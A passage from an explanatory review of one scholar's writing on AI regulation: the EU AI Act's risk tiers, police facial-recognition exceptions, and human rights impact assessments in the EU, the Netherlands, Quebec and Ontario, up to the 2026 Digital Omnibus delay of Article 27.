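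To limit the human work, Demir also tested accepting a generative model's answer only when a different type of model agreed, and sending the remaining cases to a person. This cut the generative model's wrong citations by half. Quebec's clerks could use the same method to focus on descriptions where two models disagree, though they would miss any error that both models made.

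## Her views on AI regulation and human rights

The docket experiments ended with a call to assess the risks of each use of a text generator. Gaumond's articles on regulation cover the same problem for AI in general, both which uses the law should restrict and how an organisation can find out whether its software will harm people's rights.

### The proposed AI Act

The European Commission unveiled its proposed AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Gaumond's article about it appeared in Lawfare on 4 June. In the article, she mainly explains the proposal to American readers. The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, according to what people use them for.

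| Level | Examples | Rule in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities, harmful subliminal techniques, live facial recognition by police in public places | Ban, with exceptions for police |
| High | Software for hiring, education, policing or the courts; safety components in medical devices | Requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, plus monitoring after sale |
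| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | No new duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

Gaumond also argues that the proposal's broad definition of AI matters less than its critics think. The definition covered software built with any technique on a list that included machine learning, hand-written logical rules and Bayesian estimation, a statistical method for updating an estimate as evidence comes in. Some critics scoffed that the EU wanted to regulate a theorem. Gaumond concedes that a broad definition can leave developers uncertain, but she says software that meets it doesn't automatically face new duties. A Bayesian spam filter would face none, while Bayesian software that decides which emergency patients to treat first would probably face some.

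This is a good answer to the complaint about regulating statistics, but some uncertainty remains. The Commission could amend the list of techniques, and the list of high-risk areas could also change. Even with fixed lists, developers would have had trouble classifying borderline cases such as the Laval team's docket application. Its hand-written rules arguably made it AI under the proposal, and the administration of justice was a high-risk area, but it is unclear whether explaining a court record to the public would have fallen within that area.

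Gaumond also wanted the United States to help shape the rules. American companies would have to follow the rules if they sold AI systems in the EU or if people there used the output, and fines could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. Europe's data protection law had already inspired privacy laws in nearly 120 countries. In December 2020, the EU had invited the incoming Biden administration to work together on AI, and she urged the administration to accept. But she doesn't name any provisions the Americans should try to change. She notes that the US government traditionally takes a hands-off approach to technology, so its negotiators might well have pushed for weaker protections.

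### Police facial recognition

She is most critical of software that captures faces in a public place, compares them with a database and identifies people almost instantly. The Commission had considered a five-year moratorium on it. Four member states, including France, wanted to allow it for important security reasons, while members of the public who answered the Commission's survey mainly wanted a ban.

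The Commission's compromise banned police from using live facial recognition, with three exceptions. Police could use it for specific investigations, such as a search for a missing child, and to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life. They could also use it to look for suspects in any of 32 types of crime. The Commission called these situations narrow, but Gaumond replies that they are broad, since the 32 crimes range from environmental and computer offences to terrorism and rape. Private companies could also use live facial recognition if they met the strict requirements for high-risk systems.

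She concludes that the compromise made it harder for the EU to present itself as the champion of fundamental rights in AI. Portland, Boston and San Francisco had already banned their city departments from using facial recognition in public places. The comparison with these cities is fair but limited, because the bans don't bind state or federal police.

The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023 but gave it up in the final negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. The adopted Act keeps the general ban and has three exceptions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines. However, it is stricter than the 2021 proposal in several ways:

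- Annex II of the Act lists 16 types of crime instead of 32. Computer crime is gone, but environmental crime remains.
- Police may use the software only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, as the text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter shows.
- Police must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database, though registration can wait in urgent cases. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* gives the wording.
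- The Act expressly lets national governments set stricter rules of their own, a power that Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* mentions.

The 2021 proposal already contained other safeguards. Each country decides whether to allow the exceptions, and police must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the effects on everyone's rights. A court or independent authority must authorise each use, normally in advance.

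The stricter rules partly meet Gaumond's objection, but they leave a larger gap because the ban covers only live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) points out that the Act treats the analysis of recorded footage separately, and asks whether the ban is "much ado about nothing". It makes little difference to a protester who fears identification whether the police run the software during the march or the next morning.

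Other critics went further than Gaumond. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights* reports that the EU lawmaker Svenja Hahn called the final text of the AI Act an "attack on civil rights". In 2021, Gaumond had described calls for a moratorium or a total ban without endorsing either.

### Beyond privacy and discrimination

In their January 2023 Lawfare article, Gaumond and Régis argue that people who develop and regulate AI now think about privacy and discrimination almost automatically, because those harms are easy to imagine. Gaumond and Régis want regulators to consider the full range of human rights, starting with freedom of expression and freedom of association.

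Their main example is hiring software. A company called Good Egg sells social media background checks that look for slurs, obscene language, racy images and mentions of drugs or self-harm. Job seekers who expect such a check have a reason to censor themselves, even if the software never rejects anyone. They may also avoid protests, since someone could post a picture of them there. The software also handles humour badly. A similar product flagged an employee for sexism and bigotry because the employee had "liked" a post containing a crude slang term for quiet self-confidence.

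Gaumond and Régis show that these products exist and make mistakes. They have less evidence that the products change people's behaviour, and rely mainly on the observation that many young people are uncomfortable sharing protest photos. One objection is that a privacy law that stopped employers from collecting this material would also protect expression and association, so the broader list of rights might add little.

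Their example of content moderation is a better answer to that objection. During the pandemic, YouTube replaced many human moderators with software, and the rate of wrongful removals doubled. The company later brought back some of the moderators. When a platform takes down a lawful video by mistake, the speaker loses an audience even if nobody has misused personal data or discriminated against anyone. An assessment limited to privacy and discrimination could miss that harm.

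They also insist that AI's benefits be counted. AI could relieve doctors of scheduling and note-taking, help hospitals choose the right dose of antibiotics and speed up the search for new drugs, all of which would support the rights to life and health. Translation software could open up course material to students who don't speak the language. Moderation software can spare human moderators from viewing murders and child abuse, which often leave them with anxiety or post-traumatic stress. The same system can therefore harm users' freedom of expression while protecting workers' right to safe conditions.

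Gaumond and Régis reject both the idea of a technological utopia and the idea that society is on the verge of an AI apocalypse. To support the first point, they cite a Council of Europe report that found discussions of AI in education tend to inflate the benefits. They offer no comparable evidence on catastrophic risks, so their rejection of an imminent apocalypse is more an opinion than a finding.

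### Assessments designed for AI

As a remedy, they propose the human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a project may affect people's rights, done while the developers can still change or drop it. They compare it to an environmental impact statement. Interest in the method grew around 2011, when the UN Human Rights Council endorsed principles that call on businesses to check whether they are infringing human rights.

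Gaumond and Régis think that an assessment suited to a clothing company won't work for AI, and they cite Facebook's experience in Myanmar as evidence. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a consulting firm to study its part in human rights abuses there. The firm looked at Facebook's content moderation policies but not at how the algorithm that chose which posts appeared in people's news feeds had affected the violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority.

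They therefore want assessors to study how a system works technically, from its conception through development and after its release. Early checks matter because a design is easier to change before anyone depends on it, and checks after release matter because a system can cause harm that nobody foresaw.

The model they like best comes from the Netherlands, where the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm that treated low-income families and parents with dual nationality as more likely to commit fraud. This led to false accusations against many families. Four scholars at Utrecht University then developed an assessment for the interior ministry. It covers more than 100 rights and sub-rights, suggests ways to reduce harm, and explains how to involve different disciplines and the people affected. Splitting up the rights makes them easier to check, because a developer who sees no problem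 under "freedom of expression" may notice one under press freedom or whistleblowing.

An American government questionnaire from April 2022 asked agencies to outline the "potential impacts or risks" they anticipated, giving privacy and civil rights as examples. Gaumond and Régis distrust such open-ended questions because they give developers no guidance and an agency can answer that there are no risks. They would instead ask how often the system is wrong, and why the agency needs an opaque algorithm rather than one it can explain. No law required agencies to fill in the questionnaire, and it was unclear whether any had done so. Since a 2002 law already required privacy assessments for many federal systems, they argue that requiring agencies to assess other rights would not be a radical step.

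Gaumond and Régis are also wary of leaving the details to Europe's standards bodies. In December 2022 the Commission drafted a request for ten technical standards on AI, none of them specifically about human rights. The bodies that would write them, CEN and CENELEC, specialise in product safety. Under the draft, they would have to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights but ensure the "effective participation" of small and medium-sized businesses. Gaumond and Régis expected rights experts to play only a secondary role.

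### A school algorithm in Quebec

Régis and Gaumond applied these ideas to a Quebec case in their January 2023 article for *National*. The Val-des-Cerfs school district had used AI to predict which pupils were likely to drop out within three years. The software used data such as the distance from home to school and how often the family had moved. The provincial government hoped to extend it across Quebec.

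The province's privacy regulator found that the district had not properly informed parents or adequately protected the data. It recommended a privacy impact assessment at each later phase. Régis and Gaumond think this misses the most urgent risk, discrimination. They cite research showing that algorithms that predict dropout tend to overestimate the risk for some groups and underestimate it for others. They also point to the United Kingdom's 2020 grading algorithm, which was much more likely to lower the marks of state school pupils than of pupils at fee-paying schools.

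In the short term, they propose that the regulator add a section on discrimination to its guide for privacy assessments, which were due to become mandatory in September 2023. They would base the section on the existing principle that personal information must be accurate, so that the regulator stays within its powers. But accuracy covers only part of the problem, because a correct prediction can still harm a child if it leads the school to place them in a class full of pupils at risk of dropping out.

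A full human rights assessment would cover what the school does with the prediction. It could also stop administrators from using the software to monitor teachers, or help them decide whether a pupil's address is useful enough to justify the intrusion. Régis and Gaumond favour the test in the Dutch model, which covers how seriously an algorithm infringes rights, whether it is the best means to its goal, whether something other than an algorithm would work as well, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Canadian courts use a similar test for limits on rights, so Quebec lawyers already know how to apply it. Régis and Gaumond still want a Canadian version because the Dutch one reflects European ideas of rights.

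Canadian institutions have since partly adopted this kind of assessment. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) describes the tool it developed with the province's human rights commission as the first AI human rights impact assessment based specifically on Canadian law. The tool's first part concentrates on discrimination, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Release of First-Ever AI Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool*, so it appears narrower than what Régis and Gaumond want. In Quebec, the Ministère de l’Éducation has an assessment that measures an AI system against ten ethical principles from 2024, not against the rights in the Quebec and Canadian charters.

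The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) never became law because the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025 ended all pending bills, as the law firm McInnes Cooper explains in *The Demise Of The Artificial Intelligence And Data Act (AIDA)* (2025).

### The risk of paperwork

Impact assessments often leave organisations to judge their own systems, though an organisation that wants to launch a system has an incentive to find few problems with it. It may complete the form without changing the product. Gaumond and Régis recognise this danger and propose that assessments ask specific questions, involve the people affected and be required by law.

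Specific questions on an assessment form make developers consider rights they have never thought about, such as freedom of association, but they do little when a developer knows the answer and prefers not to write it down. In that case, somebody outside the organisation must read the assessment and be able to act on it. Gaumond and Régis note that no American agency had published its results, but they don't say who should check an assessment or what should happen after a bad one.

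Their environmental comparison has the same weakness. They credit the US National Environmental Policy Act with the success of environmental impact statements, but that law requires agencies to study environmental harm, not to avoid it. The Dutch test is stronger because an honest answer to its last question can be a reason to abandon the project. The Law Commission of Ontario warns that assessments like its own are no "silver bullet" and must be part of a larger strategy.

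Gaumond's docket research is a small example of an assessment that worked. The team measured how often CriminelBART was wrong, published the poor results and concluded that the model wasn't ready. But a company with a product to sell usually has more to lose from publishing poor results than university researchers do.

### What the AI Act requires

Gaumond and Régis welcomed January 2023 amendments that would have required every user of a high-risk system to carry out a rights assessment. The final version, Article 27, is narrower. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, it binds public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also covers certain uses in banking and insurance, but exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

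An ordinary private employer therefore doesn't have to assess its hiring software under Article 27, although hiring software was Gaumond and Régis's main example. A public school in the EU that used an algorithm to predict which students will drop out probably would have to assess it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the organisation must describe how it will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a supervisory authority of the results, but it doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Because the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, often long after another company designed it, the assessment doesn't provide the early scrutiny that Gaumond and Régis wanted.

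Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone high-risk systems that Article 27 covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Police who want to use live facial recognition must meet the requirement sooner, because the Act's bans and their conditions have applied since February 2025.

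Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Gaumond and Régis had feared that these bodies would neglect human rights, but so far their slowness has been the more immediate problem.

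Some critics think the Act overregulates. Raposo (2026), for example, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time. Rights assessments add to those demands, and there will be little evidence of whether they are worth the cost until organisations start completing them under Article 27.
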